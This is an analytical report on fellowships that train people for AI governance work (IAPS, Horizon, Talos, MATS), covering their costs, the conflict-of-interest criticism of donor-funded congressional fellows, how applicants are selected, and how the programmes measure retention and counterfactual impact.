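| Applied track (GovAI, IAPS) | Practical project, reference, contacts | Has run events, projects or campaigns elsewhere | A lasting post |
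| Placement (Horizon, TechCongress, Talos) | A post, inside knowledge, contacts | Has expertise but no policy experience | A guaranteed job afterwards |
| Career advice (Successif, High Impact Professionals) | Direction, introductions | Has experience but doesn't know where it fits | Work sample, post |

### A research fellowship: IAPS

According to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, up to 45 people will take part for twelve weeks from 22 February. They start with two weeks of training, briefings and meetings in Washington, then spend ten weeks there, in London or at home. Each fellow meets weekly with a mentor and an IAPS manager. Most join their supervisor's existing work, and only a few pursue their own idea. They have less freedom than fellows on GovAI's research track, but someone is more likely to be waiting for their results.

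IAPS also has a research track and an applied track. Ordinary fellows receive $18,000 and senior fellows $24,000, and those based in Washington or London get a further $3,000. In 2026 the stipends were $15,000 and $22,000, according to the listings site Opportunities for Youth (2026). IAPS doesn't sponsor visas, but it can employ remote fellows in many countries. Working remotely may suit someone who can't spend three months in London, though they would have to get their own visa for the opening fortnight in Washington.

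Former IAPS fellows have found jobs at RAND, the Institute for Progress, the Future of Life Institute and IAPS, among others. One, Sumaya Nur Adan, helped found the Center for AI Security and Access. IAPS doesn't say what share of its fellows found such jobs, so these may be its best results rather than typical ones. More than half of the last cohort extended their fellowships by 4 to 12 weeks. That could mean their projects were going well, or that twelve weeks was too short to finish a project or find a job.

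### A Washington placement: Horizon

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical knowledge in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, previously recruited staff for the think tank CSET. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that technical people with no policy experience had been risky to hire, and that it was often easier to teach policy people the basics of AI. Horizon reduces that risk for employers by training the fellows and paying their salaries.

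Horizon fellows first take about ten weeks of part-time, mostly online training in how policymaking works and how to write for officials. They then talk to possible hosts, and are matched if both sides agree. Those who find a match work full time for one or two years, and can move from a think tank to a government office after the first year. Horizon has placed fellows at the White House, the departments of War and Commerce, Senate committees and House members' offices, according to Rutgers, which advertised the 2027 fellowship to its students. RAND and CSET have also taken fellows.

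For 2027, Horizon is offering $78,000 to junior fellows, $130,000 to fellows and at least $190,000 to senior fellows, according to Opportunity Desk (2026). Everyone also gets $17,000 towards benefits. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000, and Zwetsloot said he didn't want to pay so much that he attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. The senior rate is close to the cap on most civil servants' salaries, so a senior fellow who stays in government may well have to take a pay cut.

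More than 80 fellows received placements between 2022 and early 2026, about 20 a year, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated assessment for donors, reports that every fellow who had finished by then had stayed in policy or public service. This record is impressive, but applicants already want a public career, and some would have found one without the fellowship.

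In 2026 Horizon also created an AI Rapid Response Fellowship for people who already have relevant experience. According to Opportunity Desk, it places them in executive branch offices as soon as possible to work on AI security. The fellowship suits candidates who need little besides a post.

TechCongress, a separate programme, funds fellows with technology expertise to work in Congress. The government also runs its own schemes, including the Presidential Innovation Fellows, which began in 2012. These fellows have recently been building AI tools to speed up construction permits and preparing Department of Veterans Affairs staff to use AI, according to Nextgov's *GSA announces latest cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* (2026). A software engineer in the programme would learn how an agency works, but probably not how to draft a bill on AI risk.

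### A European placement: Talos

Talos Network trains about 50 fellows a year for work in European AI policy. Fellows join an eight-week online reading group with guest speakers, then spend a week in Brussels meeting officials, researchers and company policy staff. Talos then offers the strongest fellows a paid placement. It strongly prefers EU citizens because many of the jobs fellows might take next are closed to anyone else.

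Organisations that host Talos Fellows include the Centre for European Policy Studies, SaferAI, The Future Society and the OECD's AI policy group. Talos pays for the placements, which last four to six months, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows*. One fellow in that intake with a background in machine learning joined the Centre for Future Generations' advanced AI team to study where AI safety and EU policy meet.

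Talos, a European programme, puts the cost of a six-month junior placement at €20,000, while a year's salary and benefits for a mid-level Horizon fellow come to $147,000. Talos can therefore place many more people for the same money, but €20,000 for six months won't attract many people with a mortgage and an established career.

Talos reports that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 (70%) moved into jobs in AI policy or safety. It also has an alumni network of more than 100, and doesn't explain who is missing from the 83. It says a placement significantly improves a fellow's chances of getting a good policy job, but it gives placements to its strongest fellows, who would probably do better than the others anyway. A reader of its fundraising appeal asked whether Talos fellows reduce the risk from AI more than the people employers would otherwise have hired, and Talos has not published an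 answer.

### Does real policy work teach more than a project?

Employers who spoke to MATS recommended placing trainees in congressional offices, agencies, think tanks or groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. MATS concluded that such placements were "far more valuable" than policy projects done in isolation. It reasoned that reading can't teach people when to push a proposal, how to win over an opponent or when to compromise.

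That is plausible, but MATS had few governance interviews and didn't compare the later careers of people who took each route. Its argument is strongest for future committee aides and officials. Someone whose job will mostly be writing reports can learn a lot by writing one under a good supervisor.

A placement can also be isolated if the host assigns the trainee to write a paper that nobody plans to use. But a fellowship project can be part of real policy work. Yvette Bourcicot, a former senior US Army official, used her IAPS fellowship to help implement state AI safety laws. A planner comparing two programmes could ask who will use the trainee's work and what happens if it is late. Talos doesn't know whether placements in government achieve more than those in think tanks.

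### Committed juniors or experienced outsiders

Programmes often have to choose between young people who care a lot about AI risk and older people who have the skills but not the commitment. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes this as a difficult tradeoff in hiring for senior operations roles, where organisations usually want both skills and commitment.

A grantmaker interviewed for that review argued that it is usually better to hire a young person and give them time to learn, because commitment and initiative don't depend on experience. According to the review, the grantmaker had also started young. Junior people cost less, can more easily move to Washington or Brussels, and are less likely to have spent ten years doing the job another way.

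Experienced people can supervise others, which the field badly needs. They may know the officials whose agreement a policy requires, and a minister is more likely to take their call. They can also do serious damage if they misjudge the risks, because people will listen to them. Some employers think a competent senior professional can learn enough about AI safety in weeks. Others doubt this, at least for anyone who will decide strategy.

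Talos is trying out the second group through its Policy Leaders Programme, launched in 2026, which offers 12-month placements to people with at least eight years' experience. According to Opportunities for Youth (2026), participants in Brussels earn a base of €5,000 a month. That is €60,000 a year, while Talos had earlier told donors that a senior placement would cost €50,000. Hosts told Talos they badly needed experienced people, but Talos acknowledges it hasn't yet tested whether they achieve more than juniors.

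IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* shows that experienced people will apply for its fellowship. Ten of the 28 fellows were senior fellows, and eight of those ten had worked in government, the armed forces or elected office. They included a British diplomat who had served in Hong Kong, a US Marine Corps pilot and a former assistant director-general of UNESCO.

However, all ten of their biographies mention work on AI. Ben Carroll was already at the UK AI Security Institute, Calvin Duff had completed a GovAI fellowship and Kristina Kempkey had done research at MATS. IAPS found people with both experience and an interest in the subject, which suggests that the choice between the two is less stark than it looks. The cohort provides little evidence about whether someone who had never thought about AI policy could make the same move, and IAPS hasn't published what all ten did next.

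Recruiters might find more experienced people in other movements. In the comments on *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, its author said that experienced organisers are hard to find on LinkedIn because their job titles probably don't include the word "fieldbuilding". A reader disagreed, citing the Sierra Club, an American environmental group more than 130 years old with chapters in every state, and said that many such networks are on LinkedIn. The reader added that recruiters who are happy with the people they already have shouldn't claim that nobody else exists.

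The reader's argument is stronger when the job is to organise people. A recruiter can search for someone who has trained volunteers or built local branches, whatever their job title, then use a paid applied project to see how quickly they learn about AI. For a job advising donors on which AI research to support, a committed junior could be the safer choice, because knowledge of the field may take longer to acquire than skill in organising.

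### Criticism of privately funded staff in Congress

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Some worked for senators leading negotiations on AI law, including Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. A fellow in Richard Blumenthal's office had come directly from OpenAI.

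The arrangement was legal. According to Politico, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows who work in Congress or the federal government. Critics objected to the arrangement on two grounds.

Some feared that the fellows would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, cited bias, misinformation and threats to privacy as examples. She also thought the licensing system Blumenthal was then proposing for advanced AI would protect large companies from competition.

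Others saw a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows shouldn't work on subjects where their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

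Zwetsloot replied that Horizon didn't pursue particular policies, choose a fellow's office or screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the organization had played no active part in selecting or placing fellows. He also rejected the idea that money motivated its grants. Moskovitz promised to give any return on his Anthropic investment to charity. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff.

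Politico did find one document that was in some tension with these replies. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also wrote that it welcomed ideological diversity and didn't require any particular worldview. The wording about shared interests was no longer on Horizon's fellowship page when Politico published its investigation.

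*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) treated the fellows as part of a wider pattern of technology money in politics. Five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, while Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first Horizon fellows. Despite the smaller budget, the fellows have more direct access because they work inside the offices that lobbyists have to ask for meetings.

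A month after the Politico article, Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon refused money from donors who wanted to influence specific policies. Horizon also says it accepts no corporate or government funding, according to fundsforNGOs.

The criticism returned in 2025 over limits on chip exports. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced a bill to give American customers priority for advanced chips. His office didn't say whether the fellow had helped with the bill. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows disagreed about both export controls and effective altruism. By then Horizon had placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices.

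Neither investigation showed that a fellow had changed a bill on a donor's behalf. But donors can influence an office without giving instructions, because an office that gets a free AI specialist will probably do more work on AI. Stretton's rule would prevent this, but it would also bar most AI fellows from working on AI, at least where their funder has a view on it. Skaggs's proposal is easier to carry out. A programme could name its large donors on every fellow's public profile and ask the host to tell colleagues and visitors who pays the fellow.

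Zwetsloot has said he would prefer government offices to have their own permanent experts, so that programmes like his were no longer needed.

### When most of the money comes from one source

Zwetsloot also told the Chronicle that Horizon needed many funders to survive, a claim that is hard to check. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants totaling about $30 million, taken from US tax filings for 2022 to 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million of this in 2023, more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit.

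Another $17.4 million came through three charities that manage donor-advised funds, which are accounts from which donors recommend grants. The filings list the charity instead of the donor. Good Ventures therefore gave at least 39% of the listed money. The filings don't show whether the rest came from many independent donors or a few connected ones.

Talos is more open about its funding. Most of its money has historically come from Coefficient Giving, and it says that some governments and think tanks are reluctant to accept staff whose salary comes entirely from one American donor, and some have rules against it. This limits which posts Talos can offer, even to strong fellows.

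Talos has had difficulty finding other donors. Conrad's *Talos Network needs your support in 2025* appealed for money on the crowdfunding site Manifund, which lists the project as unfunded, with $0 raised. For 2026, Talos sought €200,000 from new donors, which is 8% of its €2.5 million budget.

Some programmes also fund others. Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which runs the AAAS fellowships, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Many hosts share backers. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) found that most of the city's new AI think tanks had links to effective altruism, with Moskovitz among the funders. A fellow could therefore train, take a placement and find a first job entirely within organisations that depend on the same donor. If that donor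 changed its priorities, the training, placement and job could all disappear.

Planners can reduce the risk by asking hosts to pay part of each fellow's salary. Small charities may not be able to afford this, but if a host can afford it and refuses, that helps the planner judge how much the host wants the fellow.

### An example: enforcement staff in Brussels

Suppose the EU AI Office can't find enough people to investigate whether AI companies obey the AI Act. An investigator has to demand documents, notice what is missing from the reply and build a case that will hold up in court. A planner asks about the last vacancy and learns that the office turned down several graduates who understood AI but had never investigated anyone.

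Investigators at national regulators, such as people who have spent years on data protection or competition cases in Lisbon or Warsaw, would be a better pool than graduates. Another course for graduates would produce more of the same kind of applicant. Most of the investigators will be EU citizens, and many will speak a second EU language well enough. They lack knowledge of advanced AI and contacts in Brussels. An eight-week online course followed by a week in Brussels, like the first two stages of the Talos Fellowship, could provide both without requiring them to leave their jobs.

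The best host is the AI Office, where the investigators would work as seconded national experts. Their own regulators would continue to pay them, which avoids the problem of American donors and keeps the programme's costs low. Talos estimates that a place at its Brussels summit costs €1,000, so €200,000 would cover 200 places there or four year-long senior placements at €50,000 each.

This plan is most likely to fail because of the regulators, who would lose experienced staff while also having to enforce the Act. The planner should get their agreement before the course starts. If a regulator refused, its investigator could apply for a senior Talos placement at a think tank. That would teach her about AI and introduce her to officials, but she would do no investigative work for a year.

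Several signs would suggest a mismatch:

- Investigators finish the course but their employers won't release them. They needed permission to leave more than they needed knowledge, and a second course won't help.
- The AI Office gives them background papers to write instead of cases. It may really have needed researchers, or its rules may keep seconded staff away from confidential files.
- They handle companies' lawyers well but can't tell whether a safety test is any good. The office should pair them with engineers, and the programme should recruit some.
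- They do well for two years and then join the compliance teams of the companies they were investigating. The programme chose the right people, but the office can't match the pay.

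## Selecting applicants when few can be accepted

Even a programme that recruits from the right pool will reject most applicants. Programmes usually shortlist applicants using a form, a work test, an interview and references. In many research fellowships, the mentor then decides whom to accept.

GovAI's process is fairly typical. According to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, applicants send in a written form, and those who pass the first round take a 20-minute test of abstract reasoning. A paid work test follows, then an interview and reference checks. Pivotal Research's form takes most people under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor they apply to. Shortlisted applicants then do a short video interview, a task set by the mentor and a personal interview.

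The later stages can take much longer. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, someone who won a place in autumn 2026 estimates spending 35 to 40 hours on the process, including 20 to 25 on written answers for nine groups of mentors, eight of which said no. MATS allowed about a week for that stage, including the tests. A recent graduate can probably manage this, but a committee aide in the middle of a legislative session might drop out.

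### Acceptance rates

MATS accepted 33% of its applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, when it had 98 fellows. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, it made offers to 126 of its 2,203 applicants (5.7%) in summer 2026. The acceptance rate may not have risen, because the 5.7% includes people who decline their offers. Counting only the 108 who had accepted by the time of the analysis gives 4.9%.

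Tech Policy Press, a publication on technology and democracy, runs a fellowship outside AI safety that is even harder to get into.

| Programme | Intake | Rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal | Typical, as of spring 2026 | About 3% | Its own estimate |
| MATS, all tracks | Summer 2026 | 5.7% | 126 offers, 2,203 applicants |
| MATS, Policy & Strategy | Summer 2026 | 3.8% | 17 offers, 445 applicants |
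| MATS, Technical Governance | Summer 2026 | 5.4% | 20 offers, 373 applicants |
| MATS, Compute Infrastructure | Summer 2026 | 2.2% | 6 offers, 277 applicants |
| GovAI three-month fellowship | Undated | About 0.5% | Its own estimate |
| Tech Policy Press | 2026 | Under 0.5% | 10 fellows, over 2,200 applications |

MATS applicants could select more than one track, so some of the 17 people in the Policy & Strategy row may have received offers for technical work. MATS had no biosecurity track that summer. The rates also depend on how many people finish applying. In summer 2025, MATS accepted about 7% of those who completed every stage.

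### Why places stay empty

A fellowship with thousands of applicants can still have empty places, because each place usually comes with a particular mentor. In summer 2026, 804 MATS applicants reached the mentors, who listed only 189 as people they would take. MATS could not have placed the other 615 without overruling a mentor. In an earlier round, some mentors did not fill all the places MATS had offered them. MATS tried to give the unused places to other mentors, but ended up with 77 fellows instead of the 80 it wanted.

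Mentors have the same reason to be choosy as employers who are short of supervisors. A governance programme also loses people who can't get a visa or lack the nationality its placements require. If these problems emerge only after the interviews, it may be too late to find someone else.

### What MATS learned from its own records

A detailed analysis of these stages, MATS (2026), appeared in May without an author's name. It almost certainly came from MATS staff, since it uses the programme's application records and attributes some of the data labelling to "Sanyu", and MATS lists Sanyu Rajakumar as running its application process.

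In summer 2026, MATS used a language model to screen application forms and score the applicants who passed. Scores for governance applicants covered research skills, analytical communication and soft skills. Mentors then interviewed or tested applicants and ranked those they wanted.

MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* compares these scores with the mentors' choices using a measure called AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen one whom they didn't. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and scores that separated the two groups perfectly would give 1. The overall score's AUC was 0.71 for policy applicants and 0.75 for technical governance applicants. These figures are partly inflated because applicants with low scores rarely reached a mentor. In the main technical track, the AUC fell from 0.82 to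 0.68 when MATS counted only applicants who had reached the mentors.

The writing test for governance applicants predicted little better than chance, at 0.53. Only 82 people took it, so the true figure could be from 0.38 to 0.69. Research skills were the best single predictor, at 0.79, and soft skills the weakest, at 0.61. Mentors ranked none of the 91 applicants with low marks for research skills. This makes sense for a research fellowship, but a programme that places people in Congress would be unwise to copy it, because someone who has spent ten years getting bills through committees may have no research to show.

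All these figures measure whether mentors wanted someone, not whether that person did well. MATS's only measure of performance is mentors' ratings of earlier fellows, which it doesn't report separately for governance. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relationship with the ratings in any of three cohorts. The test may still help screen out weak programmers, because mentors rated only admitted applicants, most of whom presumably coded well enough.

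Together, the application information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts (MATS describes this as under 25%, which doesn't match its own figures). These correspond to correlations of about 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51. Each cohort had fewer than 70 people, and fitting several predictors to so few people makes the predictors look more accurate than they are. Having ratings only for admitted people probably makes them look less accurate.

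Mentors' ratings of fellows averaged between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in all four cohorts before the 2026 changes. MATS concluded that the quality of the applicants limits the results more than the scoring system does. But mentors may judge fellows against others they have known, in which case the average would stay the same even if selection improved.

### How much selection can achieve

Research on ordinary hiring suggests that even good selection methods leave much of job performance unpredicted. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) combined decades of studies and estimated a correlation with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and is scored in the same way. The correlation was 0.33 for work samples and 0.19 for unstructured interviews.

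Training programmes in medicine have had worse results. Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues (*A Critical Disconnect*) studied five emergency medicine programmes and found that the usual selection factors did not correlate with how new doctors performed. They too could follow only the people the programmes had admitted.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a fellowship, which takes the 30 with the highest scores, and that scores have a correlation of 0.4 with later performance. The top 3% of scores average 2.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected performance of the people chosen is:

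0.4 × 2.27 = 0.91 standard deviations above the average applicant

With perfect prediction it would be 2.27. The calculation assumes that scores and performance both follow a bell curve, that the relationship between them is a straight line, and that everyone accepts their offer. The 0.4 also has to hold for all 1,000 applicants, not only for those admitted.

On the same assumptions, only about 4 of the 30 applicants chosen would be among the 30 who would have performed best, and about 5 would do worse than the average applicant. The next 30 on the list, all rejected, would average 0.68. Selection is therefore well worthwhile, but the programme would lose fairly little by swapping its last few choices for the applicants just below them.

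If political judgement is so hard to test that the correlation between selection scores and performance in a governance job is only 0.2, the people chosen would perform, on average, 0.45 standard deviations better than the average applicant. That would make it more important to watch people at work before giving them a permanent job.

### Work trials and tests of political skill

Some of the employers MATS interviewed in 2025 proposed four-week work trials, which they thought could screen four to five times as many people as a three-month fellowship. Trainees would produce less research, but employers would find out quickly who worked well with them. However, only three such trials fit into twelve weeks. To reach that number, each supervisor would have to take on more trainees at once, and the field is short of supervisors.

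In governance, short trials suit think tanks and operations teams best. A four-week trial is long enough to show whether someone can write a clear briefing and take criticism, but not whether they can keep a coalition together for a year. Trials are also hard to arrange in government, where hiring rules and security checks can take longer than the trial. Former officials with jobs and families may decline a trial, although a part-time one might suit them.

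Another, newer problem with written tests is that applicants may misuse AI tools. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes an exercise in which technical applicants judged a fictional research direction. Mentors ranked 47% of applicants with the top grade and 12% of those with the bottom grade, so the test was of some use. But of the 393 people who took it, MATS flagged 24 for misusing AI tools, and those 24 scored almost the same on average as applicants with the top grade. A policy memo written at home is open to the same misuse.

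A governance programme could test people in conversation instead. An applicant might have ten minutes to explain a safety evaluation to a former congressional aide playing an impatient senator. In a structured interview, the programme could ask every applicant about a political fight they had been in, who opposed them and what they gave up to get an agreement. It could then ask a colleague who was there what happened. To find out whether these tests work, the programme would need to keep applicants' scores and compare them with how people did later.

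### Mentors' evaluations and trusted references

Employers also told MATS they would like every fellow to leave with a standard evaluation from their mentor, covering qualities such as independence, speed and communication. The idea is promising for governance because a mentor sees, over several months, how someone deals with officials.

A form with separate marks may be less informative than it looks, though. MATS already asks mentors to rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. A single overall impression accounts for 60 to 70% of the variation in those marks, which suggests that mentors who like a fellow rate them highly on everything. A better governance form would ask for an example of each quality, such as a time when an official changed their mind after talking to the fellow. Employers would also need to know how generously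 each mentor usually rates fellows.

References have a larger effect on selection. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who didn't (MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*). Part of the gap is surely legitimate, since someone with such a referee has probably worked in the field. Applicants with a referee in government or at a policy organisation had a smaller advantage, with 12.2% ranked compared with 8.3% of the others.

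In the one cohort with suitable data, mentors rated insiders slightly higher than outsiders, at an average of 7.65 against 7.31. This is evidence against the concern that mentors admit weak insiders because of whom they know, since those fellows should do worse. But the references did not improve predictions based on the programme's other review scores, according to MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*. The comparison covers only 86 people, and the mentors who rated them may have shared the referees' idea of what a good fellow is like.

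The bias is more worrying in governance. Only 250 of the 2,203 applicants had a referee at an AI safety organisation, and a former trade official may never have met anyone who works at one. As in biosecurity, references from past supervisors would help. A programme could phone every referee, ask them all the same questions, and give more weight to those who have watched the applicant do similar work. References from trusted people in the field would still be useful for jobs that require knowing the field well.

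### What to do with rejected applicants

Since the next 30 people in the example would do nearly as well as those who got in, it makes sense to recommend them elsewhere. One proposal is that the programme write a short letter on a rejected applicant's strengths and weaknesses, so that other programmes could use the letter to skip their own first stage. Horizon has gone further with its Career Accelerator, inviting some of the strongest rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington.

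Referring rejected applicants to other programmes could work especially well in governance, where people are often rejected because of their citizenship or because no mentor covers their subject. For example, a London fellowship could refer a Polish lawyer to Talos, if the lawyer first agreed to have their personal data shared.

Programmes should share recommendations but not rejections. When programmes judge applicants separately, one can accept someone another wrongly rejected. The successful MATS applicant had already been rejected by two other fellowships, and might never have had an interview if MATS had seen their scores from those applications.

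Most other applicants need a useful rejection letter. "Apply again next time" is good advice for someone who was nearly accepted, but not for a communications manager who keeps applying to research programmes. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, has seven versions of its rejection letter, including ones for people who are overqualified or chose the wrong track.

At ten minutes each, MATS would have needed about 340 hours to write personal feedback to the 2,014 people who got neither an offer nor a place on the waiting list. Writing only to the 615 whom mentors had considered but not ranked would have taken about 100 hours. The rest could get a standard letter covering which stage they reached, what stronger applicants did differently, and which jobs their citizenship allows them to take.

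## Measuring whether a programme worked

Comparing the careers of accepted and rejected applicants can help a programme find out whether it works. Programmes more often publish a retention rate, the share of former fellows who work in the field.

### Where 647 fellows went

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay manually reviewed 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job. He found that 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 (11.1%) had done one after.

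| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship | Did one before | Did one afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 118 | 20.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Talos | 62 | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| All nine | 647 | 21.5% | 12.4% | 11.1% |

ERA fellows were almost twice as likely as average to do another fellowship afterwards, so Clay suggested that ERA prepares people for other programmes. The IAPS percentages are based on only four people.

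People often move between the governance programmes. Clay counted 13 direct links between GovAI and ERA, nine between GovAI and IAPS, and seven between GovAI and Talos. But only four of the 12 IAPS profiles showed another fellowship, too few for nine people to have moved between IAPS and GovAI. He may have counted some moves twice or included people missing from the IAPS group.

Clay thought it inefficient for more than a tenth of fellows to do another fellowship afterwards. One commenter compared it to students doing several internships, and another pointed out that some people need six months rather than three to change careers. Repeat fellowships also make success harder to measure. If someone goes from ERA to GovAI and then to a ministry, both programmes can report her as a success, and anyone who adds up their totals will count her twice.

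### How many stay in the field

Clay also estimated that about 80% of the alumni still worked in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. He called this figure provisional because he had produced it quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement. When a reader asked how he defined AI safety work, Clay replied that he had no formal definition.

He could only include people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, which he guessed was a third to a half of all alumni. A commenter noticed that he had found 218 of the 446 alumni MATS claimed, and suspected that those who had left the field were less likely to list the programme.

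An illustration shows how much this could matter. If half of all alumni are visible and 80% of them stay in the field, but only 40% of the others do, the true rate is:

(0.5 × 80%) + (0.5 × 40%) = 60%

If only a third are visible, the true rate falls to about 53%. The measured rate could also be too low, since the same commenter thought some senior people might remove a fellowship from their profile to avoid unwanted messages. If 90% of the missing half had stayed, the true rate would be 85%.

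Clay's data also include people who were still on a fellowship. They had not yet had the chance to do another, which lowers the 11.1%. If he counted them as working in AI safety, they also raised the 80%. He didn't give separate retention rates for governance and technical programmes, and MATS alone supplied more profiles than GovAI, Talos and IAPS combined.

MATS also reports that 80% of its alumni who finished before 2025 now work on AI safety or security. The two 80% figures aren't independent, because a third of Clay's profiles came from MATS. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says the rate across all such fellowships is unlikely to be much above 80% and could be lower, especially for short or remote ones.

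A programme's success rate can depend heavily on the definition of success. MATS reported that 61% of one group of fellows who extended their time there in 2024 were working full-time on AI safety within five months. But only 6% worked at technical safety organisations, while 33% were doing independent research and 17% had no job. The success rate would be much lower if it counted only people hired by safety organisations.

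Governance programmes define success differently too. Talos's 70% covers jobs in AI policy and safety. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), over 90% of Horizon's alumni moved into full-time jobs in policy and government, which could include jobs unrelated to AI. Comparing the two rates therefore can't show which programme did better.

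### What the programme added

Even an accurate retention rate doesn't measure counterfactual impact, because some fellows would have entered the field anyway. Take an invented fellowship that spends £30,000 on each of 40 people, or £1.2 million in total. Afterwards, 32 of them enter the field. If 20 of those would have done so without the fellowship, it added 12:

£1,200,000 ÷ 12 = £100,000 for each additional person

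Dividing the cost by all 32 would give £37,500, which makes the programme look much cheaper than it was.

The cost per person is higher still if some fellows displaced others by taking jobs that equally good people would otherwise have filled. If four of the 12 displaced someone who then left the field, the programme added only eight people, at £150,000 each. The loss would be smaller if the displaced candidates found other work in the field. Displacement is most likely in junior jobs with several good finalists, and least likely in posts that would otherwise have stayed empty.

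The other 20 fellows may have benefited too. If the programme helped each of them start six months earlier, the field gained ten years of work. But a fellow who turned down a suitable job to attend may have started later.

A high retention rate can mean that a programme chose people who didn't need it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that people who are less committed to AI safety when they arrive may be less likely to stay, but a programme has more room to change what they do. If 90% of a programme's fellows enter the field and 80% would have done so anyway, the programme adds 10 people per 100 fellows. If 50% enter and 10% would have done so anyway, it adds 40.

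Funders have to guess these numbers before they see results. Coefficient Giving ran a grant round for programmes that move people into socially valuable careers, most of them outside AI. It estimated that the grants would produce benefits worth about 5,500 times their cost on average, but called its estimates early and uncertain. Such estimates depend heavily on how many people the funder thinks would have changed careers anyway.

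### Asking alumni

The easiest way to estimate a programme's counterfactual impact is to ask former fellows what they would have done without it. In a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 alumni credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with providing professional connections and 21 with providing a mentor's reference. Only 123 people answered. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply, so it treats the results as an upper limit on its impact.

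The testimonials on ERA's *Alumni outcomes* page are weaker evidence. One fellow writes that ERA had "a big counterfactual impact" on a research project, but ERA doesn't publish what a typical fellow would say.

Founders Pledge interviewed Horizon fellows and found that all of them thought the programme had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service. But it considered the effect on their careers too early to judge with confidence. Fellows can only guess whether they would have found a similar job without the programme.

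More specific questions can improve estimates of a programme's effect. Animal Advocacy Careers' *Program Achievements* (2022) describes a measure based on interviews with people who took its course and then found jobs at animal charities. The measure adjusts each job for its importance and for what would probably have happened without the course. One unit is roughly the value of a top candidate appearing from nowhere and taking an average job. An AI governance programme could ask fellows whether they already knew about the post or planned to apply, and whether the fellowship introduced them to the person who hired them.

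Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes a 2020 survey in which the funder Coefficient Giving asked about 200 people what had helped them. Coefficient Giving mainly invited people it expected to do a lot of good, and most respondents were involved or interested in work to improve the long-term future. On one measure, they gave about 40% of the credit for their largest gains in expected impact to organisations and 30% to particular people they had talked to. A good conversation may therefore contribute as much to a fellow's success as the curriculum does.

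Rose acknowledges that the survey mainly captured success stories. People who had tried this work and given up were largely missing, so the funder couldn't tell how often the same courses and conversations had failed.

### Comparing fellows with people who nearly got in

A programme can get a better estimate by comparing its fellows with the finalists it rejected. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) makes this comparison for four American public service fellowships, none focused on AI. The data cover 2,141 fellows and finalists from 17 cohorts and include information from their professional profiles for up to nine years after they applied.

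The evaluators compared how much the share of people working in government changed in each group after the fellowship, a method called difference-in-differences. If fellows had already been 10 percentage points more likely to work in government before the fellowship, the method would subtract those 10 points.

In the year after the programme, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job than similar finalists. The gap then shrank but was still statistically significant eight years after the fellowship began. Finalists more often worked in universities, professional services or other private companies.

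The study also shows why retention rates can mislead. Of the finalists who didn't become fellows, 57% worked in government at some point. A programme that counted only its own fellows' jobs would have taken credit for many people who could have entered government without it.

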